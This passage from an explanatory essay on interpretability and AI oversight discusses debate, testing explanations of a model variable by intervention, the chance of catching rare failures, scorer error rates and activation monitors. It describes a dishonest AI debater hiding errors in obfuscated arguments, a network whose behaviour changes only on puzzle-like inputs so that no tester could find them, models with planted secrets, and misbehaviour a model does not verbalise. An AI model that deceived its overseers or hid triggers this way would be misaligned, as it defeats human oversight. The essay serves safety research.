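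The same kinds of tools helped on models with planted properties but not on the ordinary mistakes that Karvonen and colleagues collected. Training a model narrowly on one secret may make the secret unusually easy to detect. Nobody planted V's meaning, so the results on ordinary mistakes are probably the better guide to how well these tools would uncover it.

The weak results on causes matter for current safety work. In the December 2026 update on Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey says the team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems, often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" or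 which circumstances drove its decision. The study by Karvonen and colleagues gives more reason to doubt the tools' evidence about those circumstances than their evidence about the model's thinking.

### Refuting an account without finding its error

Suppose a dishonest debater defends the patient account with the tree of 5,000 leaves, three of them false. The researcher ignores the tree, deletes the staff entries of a hundred deteriorating patients and sees V fall in 95 of them. This shows that the patient account is wrong, although nobody knows which leaves are false. Similarly, a primality test can show that a number has smaller factors without finding any.

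The experiment avoids obfuscation because it doesn't examine the steps of the argument. The 2020 construction makes an error hard to find by making a great many steps equally suspect. The dishonest debater can still object that deleting the entries produced unnatural records, and might build another long argument for that. But the researcher can respond with a different edit, such as adding false notes to the records of stable patients. The tests also read or change V itself, so the impossibility theorem for feedback based on behaviour alone doesn't apply to them.

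Passing the tests does not prove an explanation correct, because the tests will soon expose one that predicts badly overall but may miss one that is wrong only in rare cases.

### An account that is right 99.9 percent of the time

If an account gives the right value of V on 99.9 percent of inputs, the chance that it passes 100 independent random tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

| Share of inputs on which the account is right | Chance of passing 100 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
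|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

Passing all 100 tests is only weak evidence that an account is always right rather than right 99.9 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the tests should raise the probability of "always" from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent.

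If the chart account is true in the invented hospital, the patient account is right this often, since it fails only on unrecorded deteriorations. Hospital staff would also have to notice these failures for the tests to reveal them. If they notice only one in ten, the researcher needs about 30,000 tests instead of 3,000.

Three well-chosen deletions would do better than all of these, but the researcher knows to delete the staff entries only because somebody thought of the chart account. Suppose V tracks the patient's body except in people taking an uncommon heart drug, and nobody has considered the drug. Random tests would rarely include such a patient, and deleting staff entries would not expose the problem.

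A second AI could help by proposing cases instead of attacking steps. If it suspects the drug, it only has to name one patient, and the person can look up V. This is much easier than finding three false leaves among 5,000, but it is not always possible. The AI may know from long experience that something is wrong with an account and still be unable to name a patient for whom it fails. Someone could also design a network in which V misbehaves only on records that solve a puzzle like the hash puzzle, so that no critic could feasibly produce an example.

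### Scorers and long explanations

Few people will check 3,000 predictions by hand, so another model usually does the scoring. If it makes mistakes on 1 percent of the tests, it will report about 30 failures that did not happen, along with the three that did. A person can sort through 33 cases in an afternoon. It is worse if the scoring model decides from the charts whether a patient was deteriorating, because it will then mark the three real failures as successes and the person will not see them.

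Researchers check their scorers against people or against known answers. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 descriptions by hand and found that their automatic grader agreed with them 97 percent of the time. A check like this measures common mistakes well, but so small a check would probably miss a kind of mistake that occurs once in a thousand descriptions.

The reconstruction score also needs an outside check. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, the score kept improving while descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem. They suggest that training displaces information useful to a person when other details help more in rebuilding the activation.

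Finally, a test needs a prediction, and a person may be unable to derive one from a long explanation. Anthropic's tool writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so describing every position in a text of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens. The invented account of V with 256 leaves is much shorter, but a person would have to work out all 256 leaves and combine them correctly to predict V for one patient.

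A model can do that work for the person, but then the person depends on what the model takes the explanation to imply. If two models disagree about what it implies, they can debate the question, but one of them can use an obfuscated argument, as in the version of learning the prior with an explanation as long as a library. The person could still compare each model's predictions with V. If one model's predictions were right every time, the person would know that it can predict V, but it might have worked out V without using the explanation.
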